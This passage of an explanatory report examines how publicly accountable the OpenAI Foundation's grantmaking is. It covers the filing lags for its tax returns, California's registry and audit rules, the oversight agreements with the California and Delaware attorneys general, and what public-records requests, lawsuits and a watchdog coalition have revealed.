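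Many critics are more concerned with what the status allows. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, objected that an organization this large can call itself a foundation without having to distribute its wealth. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity called the OpenAI Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

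Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared OpenAI with the California nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. Those conversions moved the insurers' charitable assets into new, independent foundations. The OpenAI Foundation also kept its assets, but it is not independent of the company.

OpenAI did not respond to the Chronicle's questions. It has publicly defended the structure but not the tax status. When the restructuring closed, Taylor argued that the foundation will have more to give away as the company succeeds. That is a reason for the foundation to keep its shares, but it doesn't explain why it should have no minimum payout or why the public shouldn't know which foreign organisations it funds.

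A better argument for the present status is that the alternative could end nonprofit control of OpenAI. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, formed to protect that control after the company considered removing it. The coalition also wants the foundation to hold more varied assets, in case AI valuations fall. Selling some ordinary shares would achieve that, but under the alternative, the business-holdings rule could require the foundation to give up its votes as well.

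Public charities get lighter rules partly because they depend on many donors, who can stop giving if they dislike how the charity behaves. The OpenAI Foundation's money comes almost entirely from one company, so it faces hardly any of that pressure and in this respect closely resembles a private foundation. This supports requiring it to disclose more. Congress could require charities like it to publish the grant lists that private foundations file on Form 990-PF, without also applying the limit on private foundations' business holdings.

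A charity that controls a company can still be more open. The Chronicle reported that observers have compared OpenAI's structure with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that controls the maker of several diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Critics replied that the Danish foundation has an independent board, established norms on transparency, and large, predictable grants each year. The OpenAI Foundation could follow its example on disclosure, without changing its own tax status, by publishing a list of every grant it has approved and how much of each it has paid.

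## How long a grant takes to reach the public record

A US charity can take until the middle of November to report the grants it made in the previous calendar year, and OpenAI's charity has usually taken that long. People who rely on its tax returns learn about a grant roughly eleven months to two years after the charity pays it. The wait has sometimes been longer because the IRS fell badly behind in publishing returns.

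### The filing calendar

A charity must file its annual return by the 15th day of the fifth month after its year ends, according to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*. The OpenAI Foundation's year ends on 31 December, so its return is due on 15 May. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends that deadline by six months, to 15 November, so using the extension isn't a sign that anything is wrong. If a deadline falls on a weekend or holiday, the return is due on the next business day, according to the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates*.

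OpenAI signed its 2024 return on 17 November 2025, which was the deadline because the 15th was a Saturday. It signed its 2023 return two days before the deadline and its 2018 return on the deadline.

The charity files the return electronically, which the IRS (2025) says cuts processing time. The IRS then posts a copy on its public Tax Exempt Organization Search and releases the data in bulk. ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer and other databases import the bulk data, so they can't get a return this way until the IRS has published it. The IRS also redacts some information, and EY (2026) reported that the agency plans to automate redaction for the returns on its search tool, which suggests that staff still do some of it by hand.

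### Calculating the lag

The delay for any one grant has three parts, which in months are

lag = time from payment to year end + time from year end to filing + time from filing to publication

The middle part is 4.5 months for a return filed on 15 May and 10.5 months for one filed on 15 November. A grant paid on 31 December therefore waits 10.5 months for an extended return, and one paid on 1 January waits 12 + 10.5 = 22.5 months. These are the waits in months for different payment dates, with two possible publication delays added:

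| When the return becomes public | Paid 1 January | Paid 1 July | Paid 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| On filing, 15 May | 16.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| On filing, 15 November | 22.5 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| Two months after filing on 15 November | 24.5 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Eight months after filing on 15 November | 30.5 | 24.5 | 18.5 |

The calculation assumes that the charity reports a grant in the year it pays it. Under accrual accounting, the charity reports a firm multi-year grant in the year it promises the money, so the wait starts at the promise, and a later instalment can become public before the charity has paid it.

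### How quickly the IRS publishes returns

The law sets no fixed deadline for the IRS to release returns. Under the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, it must release electronic ones "as soon as practicable", as the Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025) points out. The comments came from a group of researchers, charities and nonprofit databases that use the returns.

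The IRS now releases returns about once a month. It lists at least one batch of machine-readable returns for every month from January 2023 to May 2026, with four in November 2025, but doesn't show how long each return had waited. Another IRS download page, *System limitations cause some inaccurate revocation dates* (the title comes from an unrelated notice), records a posting on 17 December 2025, exactly a month after OpenAI signed its 2024 return. A reasonable guess is therefore one month for a return that makes the next batch and two months for one that just misses it.

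The system still has faults. The download page was down for about a month in 2025, according to the Aspen Institute, and the bulk PDF files had been unavailable since February of that year. The delays of 2020 to 2023 were much worse. ProPublica reported that updates began to lag during the pandemic, when the IRS was short of staff, and that the agency fell further behind after it moved the data to its own website. At one point, nearly half a million returns were missing. ProPublica's Andrea Suozzo later announced that the backlog had ended, as ProPublica added more than 900,000 filings from recent years to its site.

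That backlog delayed OpenAI's returns. OpenAI submitted its 2021 return on 15 November 2022, according to the date on an attached schedule, *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022). The nonprofit database behind Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* added the return eight months later, on 16 July 2023. It had added the 2020 return only two weeks earlier, so a grant paid on 1 January 2020 would have taken three and a half years to appear there. Other databases may have been quicker, but they depended on the same IRS releases.

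By the 2022 return, the delay was much shorter. Cause IQ added it on 19 January 2024, about two months after the extended deadline.

A published return can also lack some or all of its grant list. The Aspen Institute reported that Candid, which collects data on nonprofits, found more than 2,000 cases from fiscal years 2019 to 2024 in which the machine-readable file had only part of the list or none of it. Some files had only a phrase such as "See attachment" in place of a recipient. The IRS suggested looking in the PDF copies, but in many cases the list wasn't there either. There is no sign that OpenAI's returns have this problem. As its list of grantees grows, though, it is worth checking that the rows on Schedule I add up to roughly the total for US grants in Part IX.

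### The grants of December 2025

On 3 December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 US nonprofits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The money was for community work, such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans, rather than safety, but it is a good test of how long a grant takes to reach the public record.

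The extended deadline for the 2025 return was Monday 16 November 2026. The New York Times reported on the return on 1 December, in the article that Slashdot excerpted, and gave a total of about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations. If the foundation paid the grants on the day it announced them, the lag in months was

0.9 + 10.5 + 0.5 = 11.9

The totals match closely, which is decent evidence that the announced grants are the ones on the return. Confirming this would require comparing the 208 names with the rows on Schedule I.

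This was close to the shortest possible wait for an extended return, because the grants came so late in the year. A grant paid on 2 January 2025 would have been on the same return but taken almost 23 months to reach the newspaper. If the foundation used cash accounting and paid one of the December grants in January 2026, that grant belongs on the 2026 return, so paying it a few weeks later would delay its disclosure by a year.

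### A grant from early 2026

Suppose the foundation paid a private university $2 million on 15 January 2026 to study how to test AI models. The payment goes on the 2026 return, which is due on 17 May 2027. With an extension, the foundation has until 15 November 2027, 22 months after the payment. If the IRS then takes two months to publish the return, the grant appears in the public databases in January 2028.

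The university's return could come out before the foundation's. If the university's financial year ends on 30 June, as many do, the payment falls in the year to June 2026, and the return is due in November 2026, or in May 2027 with an extension. It might show an anonymous $2 million contribution six months before the foundation reports the grant, but that would help few people who didn't already suspect the grant existed.

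The foundation's promise to spend $1 billion in the year to March 2027 is even harder to check on time. Grants from the last three months of that period belong on the 2027 return, which isn't due until 15 November 2028 if the foundation takes its usual extension. Schedule I also won't distinguish a grant made in February from one made in October. Unless the 2026 return alone shows the full $1 billion, readers may never be able to tell from the tax returns whether the foundation spent the money within the promised year.

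### Asking the charity for the return

Anyone can skip the IRS and ask the charity for a copy, which should take no more than 30 days. Reporters seem to get OpenAI's returns much sooner than the databases do:

| Return | Filing | Appearance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Submitted 15 November 2022 | Cause IQ, 16 July 2023 | 8 months |
| 2022 | Deadline 15 November 2023 | Cause IQ, 19 January 2024 | About 2 months from the deadline |
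| 2023 | Signed 13 November 2024 | Bloomberg, 20 November 2024 | 7 days |
| 2025 | Deadline 16 November 2026 | New York Times, 1 December 2026 | 15 days from the deadline |

Bloomberg's story on the 2023 return, *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows* (Carson and Metz, 2024), called the filing "newly released" without explaining how the reporters got it. The New York Times wrote only that it had "obtained" the 2025 return. Both outlets most likely requested the returns directly, because a week or two is very fast for a monthly release.

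A request can shorten only the last part of the lag, since nobody can demand a copy of a return that the charity hasn't filed. A request could have saved eight months during the backlog, but it saves perhaps one or two now that the IRS publishes monthly. The foundation could save readers six months by filing in May, and it could post the return on its website the same day. A charity with a $167 billion stake to value and hundreds of grants to list may well need the extension for the full return, but it could still publish the grant list earlier.

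### Late and amended returns

These dates assume that the charity files on time. The daily penalty stops growing after 500 days, so if the foundation missed the November 2027 deadline, the penalty would reach its maximum in March 2029. The far more serious penalty is automatic loss of tax exemption after three missed returns, which takes effect only on the third return's original due date. A charity that filed nothing after its 2025 return would therefore keep its exemption until May 2029. OpenAI's record gives no reason to expect late or missed filings, since each of its returns with a known filing or signing date was on time.

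Mistakes are a more likely problem. A charity can amend a return at any time, for example to add a missing grantee or correct an amount, and readers may not notice. ProPublica warns that Nonprofit Explorer may not show amended returns, although a duplicate download link for the same year can indicate one. Anyone who relies on a particular grant entry should ask the charity whether it has since amended the return.

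### Comparing the lag with the pace of giving

The OpenAI Foundation's giving has grown so fast that a delay of one or two years matters more than it would for a charity that gives similar amounts to similar groups each year. Its returns record grants of $2.6 million for 2023 and $7.6 million for 2024, and the total for 2025 was about $41 million. It then approved $1 billion in about eight months of 2026, according to New York Times figures cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

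That is an average of $125 million a month. At this rate, the foundation would approve the equivalent of its entire 2025 grantmaking in about ten days. If the pace continues through 2027, it will have approved another $1.3 billion by November, when its 2026 return is due. That return will list the 2026 grants but not the larger set approved since.

The community grants are a smaller example. Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the fund behind the December 2025 awards gave another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned $50 million more for later in the year. An organisation deciding whether to apply for that money would have learned nothing about the December awards from a tax return, because the 2025 return wasn't due until November.

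Safety funders have the same difficulty. Suppose another charity has $5 million to spend in January 2027 and wants to know whether the testing of AI models is already well funded. The newest OpenAI return covers 2025, before the foundation started its large resilience grants. Critics who think the foundation is backing the wrong research face the same delay, since a two-year grant that began in January 2026 will be nearly over when the return reporting it is due. Funders and critics need to know about approvals within weeks, and only the foundation or its grantees can tell them that soon.

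The delay doesn't make returns less useful for auditing past grants. If the foundation announces $3 million for a laboratory in 2026, anyone can check that against the 2026 return just as well in 2028, and knowing this gives the foundation a reason to keep its announcements accurate. Old returns are also fine for following trends, such as whether safety research gets a growing share of grants, as long as readers remember that the latest year on file may not reflect current grantmaking.

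The returns may influence later grants. If the 2026 return lists very little for model safety, people can press the foundation about its budget for 2028, when most of the $25 billion may still be unspent.

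## State charity registries and audited accounts

State law gives outsiders a second public copy of the OpenAI Foundation's tax return and, in years when the foundation has enough revenue, a right to see its audited accounts. The second copy adds little, but the accounts can show how much of the grant money is still unpaid and when it is due. They don't have to name any grantees.

### California's registry

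Charities that do business or hold property in California must register with the state's attorney general and renew their registration every year. The OpenAI Foundation must do so because it operates from San Francisco, although it is a Delaware corporation. The California Attorney General (2025) cited the law's application to out-of-state charities in an agreement with OpenAI on its restructuring.

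On the short renewal form, RRF-1, the charity enters a few financial totals and answers yes-or-no questions, including whether it had an independent audit. It also attaches its whole federal return, so the registry's copy has the same grant lists as the IRS's and the same gaps. For example, both copies identify a British university only as "Europe".

The California Attorney General's guidance page, *Annual Registration Renewal*, instructs charities to leave Schedule B, the list of large donors, out of their state filings. A reader checking whether a California laboratory received $2 million from an anonymous source therefore needs the federal copy of its return.

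California's deadlines match the federal ones, and a charity with an extension must file with the IRS first. The registry must then process and accept the filing before the public can see it. This takes longer for filings made in May and November, when charities with a calendar financial year usually file, so the registry is unlikely to be the quickest source for OpenAI's returns.

A recent extension could have made disclosure through California's charity registry much slower. While the state prepared a new online filing system, it let charities postpone any renewal due between 7 January 2025 and 31 August 2026 until the end of that period. OpenAI signed its 2024 federal return on 17 November 2025 but could have waited another nine months to send California a copy. The record of a grant made on 1 January 2024 would then have reached the registry 32 months later.

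The registry is still a useful backup because it gets its copies of returns from the charities. A reader could have looked there for a return stuck in the IRS's backlog of 2020 to 2023.

In California, a charity that doesn't complete its filings becomes delinquent, and the state can then suspend or revoke its registration. According to the California Attorney General, a charity whose registration is delinquent, suspended or revoked may not operate or raise money in the state. For a charity headquartered in San Francisco, that is a far more serious threat than $65,000 in daily IRS fines.

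### Finding OpenAI's documents

In the Registry Search Tool, a reader looks up the charity by name, selects its registration number and opens the "Renewals" tab. Each accepted renewal has an online version of the RRF-1 and a documents tab with attachments such as the federal return. A charity can ask the registry to keep an attachment confidential, but must explain why.

OpenAI's registry entry goes back to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The entry is probably most useful for its governing documents, since ProPublica already has the returns. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited OpenAI's founding document from the registry in a letter urging the attorney general to investigate whether the charity was acting under the control of its for-profit subsidiary.

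The registry may also have a newer version of the articles of incorporation of OpenAI's charity. The charity changed its name in October 2025, and a charity that does this has to send supporting documents, such as its amended articles.

### When California requires an audit

California requires a charity with at least $2 million in annual revenue to have an independent accountant audit its financial statements. The requirement dates from 2005, according to the California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act*. The statute in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) excludes government grants from this revenue if the agency requires the charity to account for how it spent them.

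The test uses revenue, not wealth. Adler & Colvin's *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004*, a law firm's guide, explains that the attorney general treats "gross revenues" as the total revenue on the federal return. That total leaves out gains on unsold shares, so the charity that controlled OpenAI was often too small for the rule:

| Year | Gifts and investment income | At least $2 million? |
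|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,758,094 | Yes |
| 2021 | $11,728 | No |
| 2022 | $44,485 | No |
| 2023 | $5,363,248 | Yes |
| 2024 | $691,271 | No |

These sums come from the support calculation in OpenAI's 2024 return. The figures for 2023 and 2024 equal total revenue, but total revenue for the earlier years could be higher because of other kinds of income. OpenAI also reported on the return that an accountant had compiled or reviewed the charity's 2024 statements but that nobody had audited them. Both services are less thorough than an audit. In a compilation, the accountant puts the figures into the proper form without checking them, and in a review the accountant mostly questions management and looks for figures that seem unusual.

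The foundation very probably crossed the $2 million revenue threshold in 2025. It began the year with about $14 million and gave about $41 million in grants, so it needed at least $27 million more. Gifts and gains on share sales both count as revenue. It could have stayed under the threshold only if it borrowed most of the money or hadn't yet paid many of the grants. It has already paid out several hundred million dollars in 2026, so it's hard to see how it could avoid an audit for that year.

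California nonprofits must show their audited statements to anyone who asks, according to the law firm LCW. LCW's list of documents they must show excludes the management letter, in which auditors describe weaknesses in the organisation's financial controls. The registry renewal package doesn't include the audited statements, so a reader normally has to ask the charity for them.

The charity must have its audited statements ready within nine months of the end of its financial year. For 2026, the deadline is 30 September 2027, about six weeks before the extended deadline for the federal return. A reader who wants the 2026 totals may therefore get them sooner by asking for the audited accounts.

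### What the accounts can add

The most useful part for checking the promises is the note on grants payable. On Form 990, unpaid grants are a single total. In audited accounts, the charity normally also shows when the money is due. For the imaginary three-year, $6 million grant to a California laboratory, the note at the end of 2026 would show, in millions of dollars:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due within one year | 2.00 |
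| Due in one to five years | 2.00 |
| Less discount to present value | −0.23 |
| Grants payable | 3.77 |

Suppose the foundation had paid $400 million of its $1 billion in approved grants by the end of 2026, and the other $600 million was unconditional. The note would show whether most of that $600 million was due in 2027 or spread over several years. A large amount due in 2027 would be good evidence that the money would soon reach grantees. Grantmakers normally leave conditional grants out of the total, but many describe them in the notes.

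US accounting rules also require nonprofits to disclose, in a note on liquidity, how much of their financial assets they could use for general spending within a year. This figure matters more to grantees than the value of the stake. An annual budget of several billion dollars would look realistic if the foundation had $2 billion in cash and had arranged to sell another $3 billion of shares, but not if it had $300 million in cash and no sale planned.

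If the foundation reports its stake at market value, the notes to the accounts should also describe the valuation method and main inputs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. That figure depends heavily on assumptions about OpenAI's growth over 15 years, and auditors test such assumptions.

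On its 2024 return, OpenAI's foundation reported receiving services from related companies, sharing facilities or other assets with them, and having them reimburse expenses, but it listed no amounts. It also reported no legal fees, although the Delaware Department of Justice began reviewing the restructuring that year, so the company presumably paid the lawyers. Audited accounts normally give dollar amounts for significant transactions between related organisations, which would help show how far the foundation relies on company staff to run its grant programmes.

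Audited accounts can also mention major events after the end of the year. If the foundation issued its 2025 accounts in September 2026, they might describe the much larger grants it had approved by then. Accounting rules require disclosure of these events only if leaving them out would mislead readers.

None of these notes has to list recipients or separate model safety from the rest of AI resilience. The accounts are therefore good sources for total giving and the stage it has reached, but nearly useless for finding out who received a grant and why.

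### Whether the company's accounts are included

A parent organisation usually has to combine its accounts with those of any company in which it holds a majority of the votes. The foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors, so there is a good case for combining their accounts. The foundation also controlled OpenAI in 2024, but according to the return, no consolidated audited accounts included the foundation.

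Combined accounts would make the grants much harder to see. The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) reported that OpenAI's audited statements for 2025 showed $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. The foundation's $41 million in grants is about 0.12% of those costs. Its $167 billion stake would also disappear from the balance sheet, because consolidation replaces a parent's shares with the company's own assets and debts. Readers could learn about the foundation's giving only if the accounts included a separate column for the foundation.

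Consolidation would extend the public's right to see the charity's accounts to the finances of the whole business. The public learned the 2025 figures only because someone leaked the statements to the journalist Ed Zitron. The added disclosure gives OpenAI a reason to prefer separate accounts, which are also better for tracking grants. If the company sells shares on the stock market, it will have to publish its own audited accounts anyway.

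### Delaware and other states

Delaware has no charity registry like California's. A nonprofit corporation there files a short annual report with the Secretary of State that lists its address and directors but not its grants or finances. The 2024 return lists Delaware and California as states that require a copy, but Delaware doesn't post these copies on a public search site. Anyone can buy the certificates of incorporation and amendments that the state keeps, but not the bylaws, which the corporation keeps itself.

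Most other states with registries require a charity to register when it asks residents for donations. The foundation has little need to ask for donations, since its money now comes from its stake in OpenAI.

Even if the foundation registered elsewhere, it might not have to disclose anything more, because audit rules vary by state. Harbor Compliance's *Charitable Registration Audit Requirements* shows that Alabama requires no audit and that Arkansas requires one from charities with $1 million in annual contributions. A foundation funded by share sales rather than contributions could give away billions of dollars without reaching the Arkansas threshold. The main exception would be a state that posts audited accounts online, where readers would not have to request them.

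### OpenAI's refusal to supply documents

From its founding, OpenAI stated on its tax returns that any member of the public could review its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. Wired asked for these documents in December 2023, a month after the board fired and reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. According to Wired's article, excerpted in RightsTech's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* (2024), OpenAI said its policy had changed and provided only a financial statement that left out most of its operations.

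A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI provided financial statements on request and that since 2022 it had followed industry practice by not distributing other internal documents.

The refusal was probably legal. Charities must state on Form 990 whether they make these documents available, but federal law doesn't require them to release them. California's audit rule wouldn't have helped Wired much either, because the charity had about $44,000 in gifts and investment income in 2022, the latest complete year. The financial statement may have been narrow simply because it covered the charity alone and left out the for-profit companies, where nearly all the work took place.

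But OpenAI had made the promise voluntarily, repeated it for years, and then dropped it without announcing the change. That is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any disclosure the foundation can stop whenever it likes. The conflict-of-interest policy would be especially helpful for judging grants because the two boards overlap.

OpenAI has since stated its position in its 2024 return, which Altman signed in November 2025: "No documents available to the public except as required by law." The law requires the charity to provide its returns, its original application for tax exemption, and the application's supporting papers, which usually include the founding documents, to anyone who asks. The current bylaws and conflict-of-interest policy are harder to get unless OpenAI has filed them with a state.

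The foundation's audited accounts for 2025 are the most useful document to request now. If its revenue reached $2 million that year, they should have been available since 30 September 2026.

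## What attorneys general are told and what the public can see

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can learn far more about the OpenAI Foundation's grants than the public can. They can order the foundation to provide its grant records, and some of its directors must be available to meet them twice a year. But the agreements that allowed the restructuring don't require OpenAI to give either office a list of grants. The only regular public report the agreements require comes from the company, and it doesn't have to mention grants.

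### The duties in the California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is dated 27 October 2025, the day before the restructuring closed. It has 28 numbered clauses, and five of them create duties to report, meet or give notice:

| Clause | Who must act | What they must provide | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | OpenAI | The contract that lets the foundation's safety committee approve or block company actions, and any material changes to it | Promptly | Attorney general |
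| 11 | Foundation | Notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority | In advance, with no set number of days | Attorney general |
| 17 | Company | Reports on progress toward its mission | At least once a year | The public |
| 18 | Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee | Meetings | Twice a year | Attorney general |
| 18 | Senior company staff | Meetings | Quarterly, and more often as needed | Attorney general |
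| 19 | Foundation | Written notice of certain changes to the company | At least 21 days before the foundation consents | Attorney general |

Clause 18 requires the directors and staff to be "available to meet", so meetings happen only if the attorney general's office wants them. OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda and give it timely information about "its operations and progress towards its mission". The memorandum defines OpenAI to include the foundation, so the office could put grants on the agenda.

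The 21-day notice requirement applies to four events: a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that weakens the foundation's special voting shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the material facts. If the foundation sent a notice on 1 March but didn't supply a missing material fact until 11 March, it couldn't consent until 1 April.

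None of the four events involves grantmaking. Under this clause, the foundation could approve a $500 million grant without notifying anyone. It could also sell $5 billion of ordinary shares to fund grants without notifying anyone, as long as control of the company didn't change.

The memorandum has no end date, and both sides must agree in writing to terminate it. The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes.

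### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also has authority over the foundation because it is a Delaware corporation. She issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025 with conditions very similar to California's. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, compared the two texts clause by clause and found the annual public report in paragraph 15 of Delaware's statement, the regular meetings in paragraph 16 and the 21 days' notice in paragraph 17. Only California gets notice of a headquarters move.

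The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the conditions mentions advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance but doesn't mention grants. The Delaware paragraphs in Not For Private Gain's comparison don't cover grants either.

### What the agreements leave out

The California memorandum does not require a list of grants, a minimum level of safety spending or a public report from the foundation. It does not mention the $25 billion pledge either, which Taylor announced the next day. Clause 25 states that the memorandum contains all the terms the two sides agreed on, so the foundation could abandon the pledge without breaching the memorandum.

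Clause 6 comes closest to addressing grantmaking. It requires the foundation's board to ensure that the charity carries out its charitable purpose. The clause would matter if directors steered grants to their own businesses, but it would be very hard to use against a board that gave $10 million for air filters and nothing for alignment research, because both causes fit a mission as broad as making AI benefit humanity.

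The annual public report is a weak substitute. The company has to write it, and clause 17 sets no format beyond demonstrating progress toward the mission. A report that gave only a grant total would comply, as would one that left out the foundation's grants. The company had published no such report by September 2026, according to the coalition Not For Private Gain, which expected the first one soon because the restructuring closed in late October 2025. The coalition also expected the report to feature grantmaking prominently, because OpenAI has been more willing to discuss grantmaking than the rest of the foundation's work.

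The omission of grants is understandable because the attorneys general were negotiating over who would control the company and who could stop a dangerous model, and they already had legal powers to inspect a charity's grants. But it means the agreements do almost nothing to help outsiders check the foundation's promises.

### A private briefing and a compliance report

The regular meetings under the agreements are private briefings, not compliance reports, although news stories often treat them as a form of reporting.

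Suppose that in April two foundation directors tell California officials that they expect to spend $200 million on AI resilience that year. The officials can ask how much will go to model safety and follow up in October. This could be useful supervision, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to write the figure down. If it turns out to be wrong, the public will never know that the directors gave it.

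The memorandum doesn't require a compliance report, even a private one. Such a report would be dated and list each promise, the money approved and paid toward it, and the evidence. Someone would be responsible for its accuracy, and readers could compare it with the next year's. In clause 28, the attorney general states that he is relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations in agreeing not to object. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) urged both offices not to rely only on OpenAI's word when checking its compliance.

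Not For Private Gain produced a kind of compliance report itself in September 2026, using public information. It covered 20 commitments:

| Rating | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 |

The coalition could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. "Presumed compliant" mostly means no sign of a breach and no public evidence of compliance. The regular meetings were in this group because nothing about their frequency or content was public.

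### The power to demand grant records

The attorneys general can see the foundation's records even without a clause about grants. California's charity supervision law lets the state's attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and the office can order people to answer questions under oath and produce documents. The California Attorney General cites this law at the start of the memorandum and reserves all rights at the end.

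For the imaginary $2 million grant to a British university, the public tax return would show only "Europe". California's attorney general could demand the university's name, the grant agreement, the payment dates and the minutes of the board meeting that approved the grant. The office could also ask for rejected applications, which no public record includes. Those would be especially useful in checking whether the foundation avoids funding research that might embarrass the company.

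Delaware's attorney general can also subpoena witnesses and documents in an investigation. Under Delaware law, she represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice considers these to be "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. Her review of OpenAI's restructuring took more than a year, and she hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis.

Examining grants on that scale would be expensive. The memorandum requires the foundation to pay for outside experts only when they review one of the events that need 21 days' notice. If California hired accountants to trace the resilience grants, the memorandum wouldn't require the foundation to pay them. So the office will probably look closely at grants only if it has a reason to suspect something.

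The legal standard is also fairly lenient. An attorney general can act against directors who misuse charitable money or put their own interests first, but charity law largely lets the board choose among worthwhile causes. The office might find every grant lawful even if hardly any of the money went to model safety.

### What a public-records request could get

The California Public Records Act lets anyone ask a state agency for documents it holds. The agency normally has ten days to decide whether to release them, but the documents can take much longer to arrive. The law covers only records that exist, so if directors describe their grant plans aloud and nobody takes notes, the public can't request a record of what they said.

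Anyone could request the papers that OpenAI brings to its meetings, but the attorney general's office would have several grounds for refusing. The Act exempts records of the office's investigations, and trade secrets and legal advice are also protected. A general exemption lets the office withhold other records when the public interest in keeping them private clearly outweighs the interest in releasing them.

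It is unclear how these exemptions would apply to a list of grants. The office could argue that its supervision of OpenAI is an investigation, which might cover everything it receives. A requester could reply that a routine meeting isn't an investigation, and that most of the US grantees will be named on the tax return anyway. The point about the tax return is reasonable for US grantees but weaker for foreign ones, whose names the foundation can lawfully leave off.

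Delaware's Freedom of Information Act is less helpful. It gives a right of access only to citizens of the state, so an agency can turn down a reporter in San Francisco. It also excludes investigative files and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from someone else. In both states, anyone whose request is refused can sue, but the case could easily last longer than a one-year grant.

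Most of California's exemptions allow Bonta's office to withhold records but don't require it to, and the memorandum contains no confidentiality clause. The office could therefore publish a short account of each meeting, leaving out anything the law protects. OpenAI is even freer to publish the grant information it gives the officials. Not For Private Gain found nothing about the meetings' content, so if anyone had obtained papers from them through a records request by September 2026, they hadn't made them public.

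### What lawsuits and the press have revealed

The press has reported on some of OpenAI's correspondence with the attorneys general. In May 2025, Obsolete described a letter in which OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit structure. This is probably OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature*, dated 15 May 2025, which is now online. The letter concerns the restructuring, so it has no information about grants made since.

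The public has learned more from a private lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later left, sued the organisation over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Not For Private Gain collected the testimony about the foundation. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, confirmed that the foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. He also testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed.

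Asked in testimony whether the foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it didn't. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignores the foundation's duty to oversee the company. If the foundation employs no safety researchers, its spending on safety research must go mainly to other people, and outsiders should be able to find their names in its grant records.

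The trial gave the public sworn answers about the foundation's staff within weeks, while the regular meetings had produced nothing that outsiders could read. But nobody can count on a trial to check grants. The lawyers asked about the foundation because it was relevant to Musk's case, and they had no need to review its grantees.

### The five indicators

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed five signs that OpenAI was taking its charitable mission seriously. By the autumn of 2026, the record was mixed:

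| Indicator | Public evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors on both boards manage their divided loyalties | No public account of how they do so; nine of the foundation's 11 directors sat on both boards |
| A new, independent foundation director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September |
| An independent and qualified chief executive for the foundation | No appointment by early September |
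| Staff and experts for the safety committee | No sign of dedicated staff by early September |
| Better public transparency | The 2024 document that defines the safety committee's powers was still unpublished in early September |

None of the five indicators measures grantmaking, so an organisation could meet them all and publish nothing about its grants. The transparency indicator concerns other documents, such as the terms of the foundation's warrant. The coalition cares most about control of the company, and it considers oversight the foundation's most important function.

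In 2025 the coalition assessed the foundation's giving separately. It welcomed the focus on AI resilience but identified a conflict of interest. OpenAI might be reluctant to fund technical safety work that could find risks in its own models, because the findings could cost it money. It might also prefer job-training programmes that teach people to use ChatGPT. There was no evidence of either, since the programme had barely begun, but the conflict is a good reason to want grantees' names and the specific purposes of grants. A total for AI resilience would not show whether the foundation had avoided funding OpenAI's critics.

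By September 2026, Not For Private Gain approved of the foundation's programme areas and of its hiring of Zaremba and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced health and science grantmaker. Its main criticism was the slow pace. The foundation made its first full-time hires nearly five months after the restructuring, and the $1 billion it planned to spend in a year was less than 1% of its wealth. The coalition estimated that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $190 billion after the company's March fundraising, if all the new money bought new shares, which would make $1 billion about 0.5% of the stake.

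The coalition found this especially surprising because Sam Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI's leaders believe that, money for safety research is worth much more now than in ten years. This is a persuasive reason to spend soon, but it doesn't establish how fast the foundation can find good projects. Spending several billion dollars on safety research in a year would overwhelm the field, which doesn't have enough experienced researchers to use the money well.

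凤凰网 reported that the foundation has since approved $1 billion in about eight months rather than a year, which answers part of the criticism about its pace.

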